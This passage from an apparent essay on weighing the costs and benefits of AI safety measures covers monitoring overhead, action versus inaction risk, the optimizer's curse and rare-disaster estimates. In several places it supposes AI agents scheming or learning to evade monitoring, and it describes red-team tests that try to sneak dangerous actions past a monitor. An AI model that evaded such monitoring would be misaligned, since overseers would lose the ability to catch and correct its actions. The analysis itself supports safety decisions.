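The total added cost stays near 10% only if the critical tasks use about 0.1% of the computing power. If they make up 0.1% of the tasks but are long enough to use 5% of the computing power, the total cost rises almost sixfold. Developing an advanced model, one of Gooen's examples, takes enormous amounts of computing power, so a company would have to limit the expensive treatment to a few decisions within the project.

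The company also needs to recognize critical tasks accurately. If it wrongly flags 1% of ordinary tasks, it gives the expensive treatment to about ten times as many ordinary tasks as critical ones, and the total cost more than doubles. If it wrongly flags only 0.1%, the added cost rises from 10% to about 20%.

Finally, most of the harm has to come from those tasks. Suppose the expensive treatment removes 90% of the expected harm from them. If they account for 60% of all expected harm, it removes 54% of the total for a 10% increase in cost. If they account for 10%, it removes only 9%. The share is probably higher for sudden, destructive actions, such as stealing a model's weights, than for safety research that only looks good, because the harm from such research builds up over many ordinary tasks. Gooen recognizes that risk may be too widely spread for this approach but doesn't expect it to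 be, though the essay gives no data on this.

OpenAI's monitoring adds 20% overhead even though it examines only suspicious text closely. Detectors check each small piece of text that a model produces and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more computing power. OpenAI has widened this monitoring, and since August 2026 it has covered all use of Astra models with tools, so the company apparently doesn't think it can confine the danger to a few tasks yet.

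### Action risk and inaction risk

Shlegeris describes AI developers as willing to give up only a limited amount of usefulness for safety. People who want more safety can then either invent techniques that provide more of it for the same loss of usefulness or get developers to accept a larger loss.

A safety measure can lower one probability of catastrophe while raising another. Action risk is the chance that a developer's own AI causes a catastrophe through misaligned actions, and inaction risk is the chance that other people cause one while the developer holds back. For example, a careful developer might worry that a reckless competitor will overtake it.

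A hypothetical developer estimates its action risk at 4% and its inaction risk at 6%. It is considering a monitoring system that would slow it down slightly, three months of extra testing, or nine months of extra testing. The table is based on the assumption that the two risks are independent.

| Measure | Action risk | Inaction risk | Chance of a catastrophe | Chance of a catastrophe if action risk is twice as high |
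|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 6% | 9.8% | 13.5% |
| Monitoring | 3% | 6.3% | 9.1% | 11.9% |
| Three months of testing | 2.5% | 7% | 9.3% | 11.7% |
| Nine months of testing | 2% | 9% | 10.8% | 12.6% |

Nine months of testing lowers action risk the most, but the longer delay raises the total chance of a catastrophe. Monitoring is best overall. If the developer finds evidence that its AI is twice as dangerous as it thought, three months of testing becomes the best choice, and even nine months is better than doing nothing. Shlegeris likewise argues that evidence of AIs scheming would justify accepting more inaction risk.

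Inaction risk is easy to exaggerate. A developer has commercial reasons to believe that its competitors are more reckless than it is, and if several developers believe this about each other, none of them will slow down. A delay could even reduce inaction risk. Shlegeris notes that advances spread between AI companies through products, new hires, conversations and hacking. If a leading company slows down, its competitors have less to copy, so they may slow down as well.

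A company's lead may also affect how much it does for safety. If each further gain in capability is worth less to a developer than the last, a more powerful developer will give up more progress for safety. Shlegeris concludes that capability research can lead a developer to do more for safety, but expects the effect to be weaker in practice because competitors soon get the same advances.

### When developers buy the most safety for the cost

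Shlegeris describes a "rushed reasonable developer", which has the same beliefs and values as the people who want safety and would do more if competition or some other constraint didn't stop it. Such a developer will choose the measures with the best ratio of safety to cost.

The choice can also be efficient when the two sides disagree, but the developer has to accept a fixed total cost and let the people concerned about safety decide how to spend it. Employees are well placed to arrange this because they can threaten to quit, they know which measures are practical, and they can see whether the company keeps its promises. The hypothetical AI company's safety staff could then choose the set of measures that averts the most deaths within that budget.

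The result can be much worse when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs. Suppose critics demand action after a hacking scandal, and the company wants to satisfy them cheaply. It would buy the hacking filter, which is inexpensive and works well against hacking. But the misuse filter would prevent more than five times as many expected deaths, mostly from biological weapons.

Shlegeris gives several examples of this problem. Employees may complain about dangers they haven't thought through. Outside assessors need arguments that their audience will accept, so they may concentrate on what is easiest to prove. Lawmakers have to choose, in advance, measures that inspectors can check, and they have to resist companies that lobby to weaken them. A legal limit on total risk would avoid some of these difficulties, but Shlegeris thinks an effective one is unlikely.

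People outside the company should therefore consider how likely their campaign is to succeed as well as how good the measure is:

expected benefit of a campaign = harm the measure removes × increase in the chance that the company adopts it

A campaign that adds two percentage points to the chance that a measure worth 2,000 lives is adopted saves 40 expected lives, while one that adds 20 points for a measure worth 500 lives saves 100. Measures that outsiders can easily understand and check have an advantage in such campaigns. Shlegeris favors measures that still work when a company adopts them halfheartedly.

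### Whether customers or research should give up computing power

Gan studies a related trade-off for a single AI company regulated by the government. The company divides its chips among serving customers, capability research (which makes its models more powerful) and safety research. Extra chips for safety must come from one of the other two uses, and Gan calculates which shift reduces danger more for each unit of service that customers lose.

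The company starts with 50% of its chips doing capability research, 5% doing safety research and 45% serving customers. At full speed, it takes 18 months to get from an AI that can automate coding to one that outperforms top human experts. During this time, people could permanently lose control of AI. Some of the danger builds up every month that a powerful model exists, and some comes from each increase in capability. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces all later danger.

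A regulator limits customers' losses to 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received over the 18 months, equivalent to about two months of service. This value rises with the square root of the computing power used, so a 22% cut in the chips serving customers reduces it by 11.5%. The regulator also forbids the company from delaying any advance by more than 12 months, in case a competitor overtakes it.

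Taking chips from capability research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, so one percentage point taken from research removes about 25% more danger than one taken from customers. But it also delays the end of the 18 months by about three days, so customers wait longer for better models. They may also wait longer for more computing power, because the research chips become free only when the capability research is finished. How much this second wait hurts customers depends on how many of those chips they could use.

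| Source of one more percentage point for safety | Danger removed | Customer services lost | Danger removed per unit of services |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.033 | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers could use all the freed chips | 0.041 | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if customers could use none of them | 0.041 | 0.37 | 0.111 |

The break-even point is when customers could use 63.5% of the company's chips after the research ends. Above that, getting extra safety by taking chips from customers sacrifices less than taking them from capability research. Below that, chips should come from capability research too.

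If all the extra chips come out of customers' share, the company can raise safety research's share from 5% to 14.8% for the whole period, which lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Giving safety research more than a third of the chips at first, then dropping back to 5% halfway through the growth in capability, lowers the chance to 51% for the same loss to customers. Safety knowledge gained early protects against more of the danger because more of it is still to come, and customers lose less at that stage because the company has fewer chips and weaker models.

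If the initial chance of catastrophe is 25% instead of 75%, the same approach lowers it to 14%. The two results are really one estimate applied to two starting points. In Gan's model:

chance of catastrophe = 1 − e^(−H)

H is the danger added up over the 18 months. It falls from 1.386 to 0.714 in the first case and from 0.288 to 0.148 in the second, a reduction of about 48.5% in both.

That reduction depends heavily on assumptions. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also bases the effectiveness of safety research on that example, setting it so that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. The fall to 51% therefore partly reflects a judgment about how much a pause would help. Gan also assumes the starting division of chips, a tenfold gain in research speed and service quality,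 and that half of the normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power.

The absolute numbers depend especially on the assumption that the danger ends after 18 months. In one variation where it continues, a constant rule with the same limit on lost services leaves the chance of catastrophe above 99%. The choice between customers and research hardly changes in Gan's tests of continuing danger, so that part of the analysis depends less on the absolute numbers being right.

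But the choice also depends on how the chips are divided at the start and how large the safety effort is. If capability research starts with more than 64% of the chips, it should give some up, however many of them customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts suggest that at least 73% of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers, and Gan concludes that extra safety research there should come from slowing capability research. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the 73% includes free users and the company's internal use. There is also a stronger case for taking chips from capability research when the safety effort is much larger, because customers lose more from each cut as their share shrinks.

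### When people respond to a safety measure

A measure's benefit shrinks if attackers switch to something else:

net harm removed = harm prevented × (1 − share of attackers who switch × harm from the new method relative to the old one)

Suppose a safeguard stops attacks that would have caused $500 million in damage a year, and 60% of the attackers switch to a method that does half as much damage. The net benefit is $350 million a year. If the new method does twice as much damage, the safeguard increases total damage by $100 million a year. By Stewart and Mueller's estimates, a successful bombing causes half the losses of a successful hijacking, so hardened cockpit doors would keep half of their benefit even if every hijacker they stopped turned to bombs and was just as likely to succeed.

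The people a measure protects may also take more risk because they feel safer, an effect known as risk compensation. In 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. An AI developer might similarly release a more powerful model, or give its agents more freedom, because it trusts its new safeguards.

More safety work may not reduce the risk of catastrophe at all if developers respond by releasing more capable systems. In a simple model, a developer chooses the capability C of the system it releases, and S is the amount of safety work. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so doubling the safety work allows twice the capability at the same risk. If the system's value equals its capability and a catastrophe is worth zero, the developer maximizes expected value by choosing C = S. The chance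 of avoiding a catastrophe is then about 37% for any amount of safety work.

Safety work can make a catastrophe more likely if the world without the system is also worth something. Suppose that world is worth one unit. The developer then maximizes (C + 1) × e^(−C/S), where C is the system's capability and S is the amount of safety work, by choosing C = S − 1. With two units of safety work, the developer releases a system with a capability of one, and the chance of avoiding a catastrophe is 61%. With four units, the developer raises the capability to three, and the chance falls to 47%. It would have risen to 78% if the developer had kept the capability at one.

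The developer is acting rationally by its own standards, because the gain in capability outweighs the added risk. Other people may disagree, since a catastrophe would harm them too and they might not share in the profits. The result also depends on the assumption that more capability is always worth having. If a capability of three were the most anyone could use, 12 units of safety work would bring the chance of avoiding a catastrophe back up to 78%. Nobody has measured how strongly AI developers respond in this way, so the model is only a reason to check for the effect.

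A measure's benefit can be checked by calculating how much extra risk-taking would cancel it. If a measure removes a fraction f of the harm, and harm is proportional to how much people use the system, the benefit disappears when use rises by f/(1 − f). For a measure that removes 20% of the harm, that is a 25% rise, while one that removes 90% still helps unless use reaches ten times its original level.

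The most dangerous measures in this respect are those that seem much more effective than they are. Suppose a developer believes a new test halves the risk, so it doubles its use of AI agents and expects the total risk to stay the same. If the test actually removes only 10% of the risk, expected harm rises by 80%. An accurate estimate of a weak measure's effect can therefore prevent more harm than the measure itself.

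### Safety work that would have happened anyway

A measure's benefit should also exclude any harm that would have been averted without it. If a charity pays for a safeguard that averts 500 expected deaths a year, but the AI company would have bought it six months later, the charity has averted 250 expected deaths in total. The company may also spend the money it saved on making its AI more powerful.

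Companies have commercial reasons to prevent many kinds of failure, though they may not do enough. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies an AI model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. Accidents damage the firms' reputations or lead to fines, and both the firms and the supplier can reduce accidents with more safety training. Competition generally leads the firms to invest more in safety than would maximize the industry's total profit. The supplier may invest too little, because the fees it negotiates give it only part of the value it creates for the firms.

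Tsoy finds that minimum safety standards increase investment, although strict ones cut profits and might drive the supplier out of the market. The analysis covers everyday accidents but not catastrophic risks. Companies probably have even weaker incentives to prevent catastrophes, since a large enough one would mostly harm people who never bought the product. Outside funding is therefore likely to achieve more by reducing dangers that customers don't notice than by making chatbots more polite.

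Some people in AI safety argue that preventing small, visible incidents can backfire, because these incidents persuade companies and governments to act. OpenAI, for example, tightened its security after the incident involving Hugging Face. But this is a weak reason to leave known faults in place. Incidents harm real people, nobody can be sure that the next one will stay small, and governments may not respond well. The argument is stronger when donors choose between types of safety work, because some types, such as research on verifying international treaties, don't hide warning signs.

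### Judging risk against competitors

Several AI companies let a competitor's behavior affect their own safety standards. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes policies that allow a company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that "we may adjust our requirements" if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI added that it would first confirm that the risk had changed and publicly acknowledge the adjustment.

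The reasoning behind these policies resembles the definition of uplift. If criminals can get the same help from a competitor's model, strict safeguards annoy legitimate users without stopping many crimes. The company could then relax them without increasing the total risk much, and perhaps spend the savings on measures that do more good.

GovAI accepts comparisons with a world where people have no access to AI, but has several objections to comparisons with competitors. A company can't easily tell how capable a competitor's model is or how well its safeguards work, so it may weaken its own safeguards by mistake. Some harms, such as those from bad medical advice, also grow with the number of users, so a second careless company with its own customers adds more accidents even if the first is just as careless.

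Small increases can also add up without anyone noticing, which GovAI calls a "boiling frog" effect. Suppose several companies take turns relaxing their safeguards, and each change raises the total risk by 3%. Every company can truthfully describe its change as minor, but after 20 changes the risk is 81% higher. Standards could also collapse if one company's decision allowed all the others to weaken their safeguards at once. Measuring each new model against a fixed baseline, such as the risk in a particular year, would make a gradual increase visible.

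These comparisons can also hide the value of acting together. Suppose two companies offer equally capable models, and criminals will cause 1,000 expected deaths a year if either model lacks good safeguards. When neither has them, each company can correctly calculate that adding them on its own would save nobody. Both would put the measure at the bottom of their rankings, although they would save 1,000 expected lives a year if both adopted it.

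## Ranking measures on unreliable estimates

A company that ranks safety measures and chooses the top one will usually get less than it expected, even if it doesn't overrate measures on average. Its estimates of effects, costs and other people's responses all contain errors, and a measure is more likely to rank first if the errors favor it.

### Why the top measure disappoints

Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In one of their examples, quoted in the forum entry *Optimizer's curse*, an analyst compares three options whose true values are all zero. The estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so an analyst who picks the option with that estimate should expect its true value to fall short by that amount.

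The curse weakens as the real differences between options grow. If the options are one standard deviation apart, the analyst picks the best one 73% of the time, and the average disappointment is 0.54. At three standard deviations, the analyst picks the best one 98% of the time, and the average disappointment falls to 0.07. Smith and Winkler (2007) published these figures as a correction after a consultant spotted a mistake in their simulation. They had originally put the disappointment in the one-standard-deviation case at 0.22, less than half the corrected figure.

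If every estimate is equally uncertain, the measure with the highest estimate is still the best choice. That estimate is likely to be too high, however, which mainly affects the decision about how much to spend, because the measure may not be worth its price. If some estimates are much less certain than others, the ranking can also be wrong, because the least certain estimates are the most likely to be far too high and therefore to rank first.

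### A simulation of 100 threats

In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?*, the blogger titotal (2026) tried to estimate how large the curse could be when people rank threats to humanity's survival. The simulation starts with 100 threats whose true probabilities of causing extinction follow a power law. None is below one in 10 million, and the number of threats at or above a given probability falls tenfold each time that probability rises tenfold. The simulation then multiplies each true probability by a random error to produce an estimate. About two-thirds of the errors are within a factor of 100 in either direction. Finally, it picks the threat with the highest estimate.

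Over several thousand runs, the top threat typically seemed to have about a 1% chance of ending humanity, when its true chance was about one in a million. In one run, the estimate was 6.64% and the true figure was 0.00002%. The median overestimate was by a factor of about 60,000.

Reducing the errors from two orders of magnitude to one shrinks the overestimate about a hundredfold. The overestimate also grows with the number of threats, because each additional threat is another chance to make a very large error. The median overestimate is a factor of about 1,000 with ten threats and about a million with 1,000 threats.

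The assumption about true probabilities matters at least as much. Under this power law, nine in ten threats have a true probability within a factor of ten of the minimum, and only one in 100,000 has a true probability of 1% or more. An estimate of 1% is therefore almost certain to be far too high, even before the threats are ranked. Because no estimate can exceed 100%, a threat can be overestimated by a factor of 50,000 only if its true probability is below one in 50,000. The simulation assumes that nearly all threats are that unlikely, so we can't use it to find out whether a real threat is.

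In the comments, dan.pandori similarly argued that the model made the true threats too alike and the errors too large, and that these choices fully explained the result. titotal replied with a version that had more varied threats and errors of 1.5 orders of magnitude, and the median overestimate was still more than a factor of 100. That supports the claim that the curse can be serious, but these two fairly modest changes also made the overestimate several hundred times smaller. Jack_S objected that the model leaves out how people revise their estimates as evidence comes in, and that several people had identified the danger from AI independently, often long before anyone ranked it. In titotal's view, the groups that study these threats are close enough to share the same mistakes.

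The factor of 50,000 depends too much on its assumptions to use as a correction. A more useful version for choosing between safety measures has 50 "grounded" threats, whose estimates have errors of one order of magnitude, and 50 "speculative" threats, whose estimates have errors of two. The top speculative threat typically looked 175 times as dangerous as the top grounded one, but the grounded one was actually four times as dangerous as the speculative one.

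The curse should be milder for measures than for threats. A company usually compares a few dozen measures at most. A measure that removes 20% of a danger can't seem more than five times as effective as it is, because no measure can remove more than 100%. As with misuse, overestimating one danger doesn't change the ranking of the measures against it. But it can distort comparisons with measures against other dangers by more than any error in estimating effectiveness could.

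### Correcting two estimates by hand

Smith and Winkler recommend correcting estimates with Bayesian methods, which they call "disciplined skepticism". The analyst starts with a prior, a description of how well measures of this kind usually work, and moves each estimate toward it, adjusting less reliable estimates more.

Suppose a company estimates that an untested alignment method would avert 10,000 deaths per million dollars and an identity check for customers would avert 1,000. These estimates could be wrong by large factors, so it is easier to work with their base-10 logarithms, which are 4 and 3. On this scale, the error in the alignment estimate has a standard deviation of 1, or a factor of ten. The identity check has been tried elsewhere, and the error in its estimate has a standard deviation of 0.25, or a factor of about 1.8.

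The company believes that such measures typically avert about 100 deaths per million dollars, which has a logarithm of 2, with a spread of 0.5. This means that about two-thirds of them avert between 32 and 316. The correction is:

weight on the estimate = spread² ÷ (spread² + error²)

corrected logarithm = 2 + weight × (estimated logarithm − 2)

For the alignment method, the weight is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 1) = 0.2, so the corrected logarithm is 2 + (0.2 × 2) = 2.4. For the identity check, the weight is 0.25 ÷ (0.25 + 0.0625) = 0.8, and the corrected logarithm is 2.8.

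Converting these back to ordinary numbers gives medians of 251 and 631 deaths. The averages, which the company needs for ranking by expected harm, are higher:

average = median × 10^(1.151 × remaining variance)

The remaining variance is the weight times the squared error, or 0.2 for the alignment method and 0.05 for the identity check.

| | Alignment method | Identity check |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated deaths averted per $1 million | 10,000 | 1,000 |
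| Weight on the estimate | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Corrected median | 251 | 631 |
| Corrected average | 427 | 720 |

The alignment method seemed ten times as good as the identity check, but the company should now expect it to avert about 40% fewer deaths per dollar than the check.

However, this reversal is sensitive to the prior. The alignment method would rank higher if measures typically averted more than about 240 deaths per million dollars instead of 100, or if the spread were above about 0.65 instead of 0.5. With a spread of 1, its corrected average would be about 3,800, compared with about 1,000 for the identity check. A company that expects a few measures to be far better than the rest has less reason to dismiss one that looks exceptional.

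### Where a prior could come from

The best source is a record of what similar measures achieved. Collections of cost estimates, such as the one Tengs and colleagues gathered for 587 life-saving measures, are easier to find, but their figures vary more than the true values do because they include estimation error.

An analyst can allow for this with a hierarchical model, which infers the prior from the whole set of estimates. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, notes that Smith and Winkler used this approach, as did a paper that the post's author co-wrote a year later. In the simplest version, the analyst subtracts the variance due to error from the variance of the estimates. Suppose the logarithms of a company's estimates have a standard deviation of 1.1 and a typical error of 1. The true spread is then √(1.21 − 1), or about 0.46. If the typical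 error is really 0.8, the true spread is about 0.75, which would put the alignment method back in first place. The company therefore needs to know how large its errors are, and it may know even less about that than about the measures themselves.

A cruder adjustment can still help. According to titotal, the charity evaluator GiveWell divided its estimate of the benefits of deworming children by about eight, largely because the estimate relied on a single randomized trial. titotal looked for similar adjustments in estimates of existential threats and found none.

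One objection is that a prior from one field may not apply in another. Jim Buhler, another commenter, was willing to judge a new global health program by how well others had worked, but saw no reason to expect efforts to prevent human extinction to be about as good as those programs. This seems right for safety measures too. Results from reactor upgrades are weak evidence of how many deaths a dollar of AI monitoring would avert. They may be more informative about narrower questions, such as how often measures work as well in use as their designers expected. A company could also build its own prior by recording a forecast of each measure's observable effects and checking it a year later.

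### How much experts disagree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a study of AI safety research, gives some idea of how large the errors in expert judgment can be. It tested whether AI models could tell which of two research proposals experienced researchers would prefer. Choosing research isn't the same as choosing a filter or a barrier, but both come out of the same budget, and developers may soon want AI to help choose research.

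Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched that of researchers in the other pair only 53% of the time, barely above chance. After the discussions, agreement was 68% among judgments that researchers were strongly confident in. Some of the original disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because somebody had misread a proposal.

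A rough calculation, assuming normally distributed scores, suggests that at 53% agreement only about 9% of the variation in one researcher's preferences is shared with the others, compared with about 54% at 68% agreement. Under the correction above, a company should therefore give a weight of about 0.09 to a single quick review and about 0.54 to a confident review that has been discussed. These weights are generous because researchers can agree and still be wrong about which research will prevent harm.

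For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a strongly confident researcher had scored one proposal at least two points above the other. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose it 60% of the time, and the weakest 41%. The margin of error for each model is about ten points, so the test could distinguish only Fable 5 from guessing, and only narrowly.

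Reversing the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, despite instructions not to. On the 18 pairs that shared a question, their accuracy improved by 17 points when the researchers removed the question.

A reader of the *TASTE* post on LessWrong doubted that either the people or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The researchers initially had 90 minutes for five questions, or about six minutes per proposal, so they might have agreed more if they had had longer. Fable 5 improved with more reasoning, from 48% at its lowest setting to 60% at its highest.

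Strong general ability doesn't seem to make a model a good judge of which safety research to fund, at least by the standard of what experts prefer. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although Baig and colleagues rank both among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

### When rare disasters dominate the average

The correction above assumes that an analyst's estimates are as likely to be too high as too low. For catastrophes, estimates based on past losses are usually too low. Losses can be heavy-tailed, meaning that events far larger than normal are rare but not rare enough to ignore, and most loss records are too short to include the largest ones.

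titotal lists war deaths, terrorist attacks, earthquakes, floods and wildfires among the dangers that approximately follow power laws over some range. The exponent, which describes how quickly large events become rarer, is typically between 2 and 3. With an exponent of 2, events at least ten times as large are ten times as rare. With 2.5, they are about 32 times as rare.

Suppose accidents of a certain kind kill between ten and a billion people, and the number of deaths follows a power law with exponent 2. Each tenfold range of deaths then contributes equally to the average, so accidents that kill between 10 and 100 people add as much expected harm as those that kill between 100 million and a billion. The true average is 184 deaths per accident, but the average in a typical record of 100 accidents would be about 65. In about nine records out of ten, it would be below the true average.

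This can change which measure is better. The table compares a measure that prevents every accident with fewer than 1,000 deaths and an emergency plan that limits every accident to a million deaths.

| | Exponent of 2 | Exponent of 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average deaths per accident | 184 | 30 |
| Share of accidents with fewer than 1,000 deaths | 99% | 99.9% |
| Expected harm removed by preventing those accidents | 25% | 90% |
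| Expected harm removed by the emergency plan | 32% | 0.2% |

With an exponent of 2, the emergency plan is the better measure, though people would need it in only one accident in 100,000. With an exponent of 2.5, it is almost worthless.

A record of 100 accidents would probably be enough to tell these exponents apart, but not to establish that the same pattern continues up to a million deaths. Many power laws don't hold that far. titotal cites a study of 15 natural phenomena that seemed to follow power laws. Only two clearly did, and a third fitted a double power law. The rest were inconclusive or had fewer very large events than a power law predicts. An analyst should therefore calculate a measure's benefit against the largest disasters separately, using a model of how they could happen, instead of extrapolating from smaller ones.

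### When the model may be wrong

Such a model may give a tiny probability, and then the chance that the model itself is wrong can matter more than the answer. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is:

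P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it does, then:

P(X) = (0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

That is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw.

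A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between one in 1,000 and one in 100 biomedical papers if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Experts have made serious mistakes even when they knew the stakes. In 1954, the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons. Their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7, so the explosion reached 15 megatons, and its fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

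The paper's main example is the fear that particle colliders could destroy the Earth. Physicists had calculated that RHIC, an American collider, had a chance below two in a billion per year of making a dangerous form of matter. Their argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance that the argument failed somewhere would be 0.3%, more than a million times the calculated risk. RHIC had been running for five years before anyone noticed a gap in the reasoning. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. The corrected estimate was even lower, at less than one in a trillion per year, but it also depends on a complex argument.

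*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) puts the chance of a mistake in the safety assessment for the larger collider at CERN at roughly 1% or 10%, and treats this chance as the main part of the upper limit on the risk. It is only an upper limit because a flawed proof of safety doesn't make an experiment dangerous. The estimated risk is proportional to the chance of disaster given a flaw, which is the hardest number in the formula to estimate. Ord and colleagues say that few people would claim to know it.

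They acknowledge that a flaw could make the true risk lower than the calculated one, but when the calculated risk is close to zero, there is almost no room for that. Their own argument could also be wrong, but even if the chance of that were 90%, the one-in-a-billion estimate would still rise to about one in 10 million. The argument matters much less for moderate risks, where it might raise an estimate from 10% to 10.001%.

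Anyone comparing safety measures should therefore look for those that would still work if the model were wrong. In the one-in-a-billion example, a measure that removes 90% of the calculated risk removes less than 0.1% of the total. A cruder measure that halves the harm from any accident, including those nobody has thought of, removes half of the total. Independent arguments also help. CERN's case relied on three: that tiny black holes would evaporate, that any that didn't would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and that if they could lose it, they would either take longer than the planet's natural lifetime to consume the Earth or already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. The collider could be dangerous in this way only if all three were wrong.

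### Checks before spending

A company has to choose between safety measures even when its estimates are unreliable. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that imprecise and contested probabilities are unavoidable in risk management. But an analyst can check how much a decision depends on the least reliable estimates.

Suppose the invented AI company has $20 million a year to spend on either a wider misuse filter or monitoring of its AI agents. It expects the filter to prevent 2,000 of the 5,000 yearly deaths from biological misuse. The benefit of monitoring depends on whether the agents learn to evade it. The company thinks monitoring is equally likely to prevent half of the 10,000 deaths from misaligned AI or none, so the expected number of deaths prevented is 2,500.

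Ranges show the difference between these measures more clearly than single numbers do. The filter might avert between 1,500 and 2,500 deaths, while monitoring might avert 5,000 or none. But ranges can mislead when two measures depend on the same uncertain number. If misaligned AI causes between 1,000 and 100,000 deaths a year, a measure that removes 20% to 30% of them averts between 200 and 30,000, and one that removes 5% to 10% averts between 50 and 10,000. Much of these ranges overlaps, but the first measure always averts more deaths because both percentages apply to the same total. Analysts should therefore compare the measures within each simulated case rather than compare their final ranges.

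To decide whether monitoring is worth buying at all, the company can calculate a break-even probability:

break-even probability = cost ÷ (value of the loss × fraction of the risk removed)

At the Transportation Department's value of $14.2 million per life, a catastrophe that killed a million people would be a loss of $14.2 trillion. Monitoring removes 25% of the risk on average, so it is worth $20 million a year if the yearly chance of catastrophe is above a break-even probability of about one in 178,000. If monitoring removed only 1% of the risk, the break-even probability would be about one in 7,100. An executive who puts the chance at 0.1% and another who puts it at 10% can therefore agree to buy monitoring without agreeing on the probability. A break-even probability is less helpful when the only estimates near it come from a calculation that might be wrong.

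The company can use the same idea to compare monitoring with the filter. If the other estimate is right, monitoring averts more deaths as long as it has more than a 40% chance of working, or as long as misaligned AI causes more than 8,000 deaths a year. But small errors in both numbers could reverse the ranking. With a 44% chance of working and 9,000 deaths, monitoring would avert 1,980 deaths, slightly fewer than the filter. Neither change would be enough by itself, so analysts should vary several inputs at once. When titotal varied one assumption at a time, the simulation always overestimated the top threat by at least a factor of ten, but a combination of favorable assumptions produced an underestimate.

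Since the choice is this close, the company might do better to find out more before paying. If it could learn for certain whether monitoring works, it would buy monitoring if it does and the filter if it doesn't:

(0.5 × 5,000) + (0.5 × 2,000) = 3,500 deaths averted a year

That is 1,000 more than it can expect by choosing monitoring now. This gain is the value of perfect information, which is the most any test can be worth.

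A real test would sometimes be wrong. Suppose a team tests monitoring by trying to sneak dangerous actions past it, and the result is correct 80% of the time. If monitoring passes, the chance that it works rises to 80%, and the company can expect it to avert 4,000 deaths a year. If it fails, that number falls to 1,000, so the company buys the filter, which averts 2,000. The two results are equally likely, so with the test the company can expect to avert 3,000 deaths a year, 500 more than without it. If the filter averted only 800 deaths a year, the test wouldn't help, because the company would choose monitoring whatever the result.

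Testing also takes time. If the company waits three months for the results before buying anything, it averts an expected 2,250 deaths in the first year, fewer than the 2,500 from buying monitoring at once. Waiting averts more deaths only if the company will use the measure for more than 18 months. But if the company can cancel monitoring and get back the unspent money, it can start monitoring now, test it during the first three months, and switch to the filter if the test goes badly. This would avert an expected 2,875 deaths in the first year.

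## Whether expected value should decide

Better estimates can't settle every disagreement over safety measures, because two people could agree on every probability and cost and still choose different measures. One might want the fewest deaths on average, while the other wants extra protection against the worst disaster, or thinks no company should expose its neighbors to more than a certain risk.

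### The case for expected value

Suppose a town of a million people can afford one of two measures. The first would certainly save ten lives. The second has a 1% chance of saving 2,000 lives and would otherwise save nobody. Someone who follows expected value would choose the second because it saves 20 lives on average, even though it will probably save nobody.

One reason to accept this is that governments make many such choices. A government that faced 500 independent choices like the town's would have about an 88% chance of saving more lives by always picking the second kind of measure. But this argument is weak for the largest catastrophes, which may happen once or never.

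A better argument for using expected value with rare disasters is based on each person's own risk. If nobody knows who will be in danger, the first measure lowers every resident's risk of death by 10 in a million, and the second lowers it by 20 in a million. Everyone then has a selfish reason to prefer the second, even if the town never faces such a choice again. The argument is weaker when some people bear much more of the risk than others, or when a disaster would destroy something besides its victims' lives, such as a country's government or humanity's future.

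Agencies usually follow expected value for ordinary risks. *Homeland security* (Stewart, Ellingwood and Mueller, 2011) describes governments as normally risk-neutral, meaning they treat a 1% chance of losing $1 billion like a certain loss of $10 million. But many decision-makers become risk-averse about rare and very large losses, and will pay more than the expected loss to avoid them.

### Filtered vents after Fukushima

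After the 2011 accident at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, American nuclear regulators had to decide how far to trust expected value. Operators at the plant had trouble releasing pressure from the containments around the reactors. In March 2012, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered the owners of 31 boiling water reactors with Mark I or Mark II containments to install reliable vents. Venting can keep a containment from bursting, but after the core has melted it also releases radioactive material. NRC staff therefore considered requiring stronger vents that would work during a severe accident, with or without filters to catch the material.

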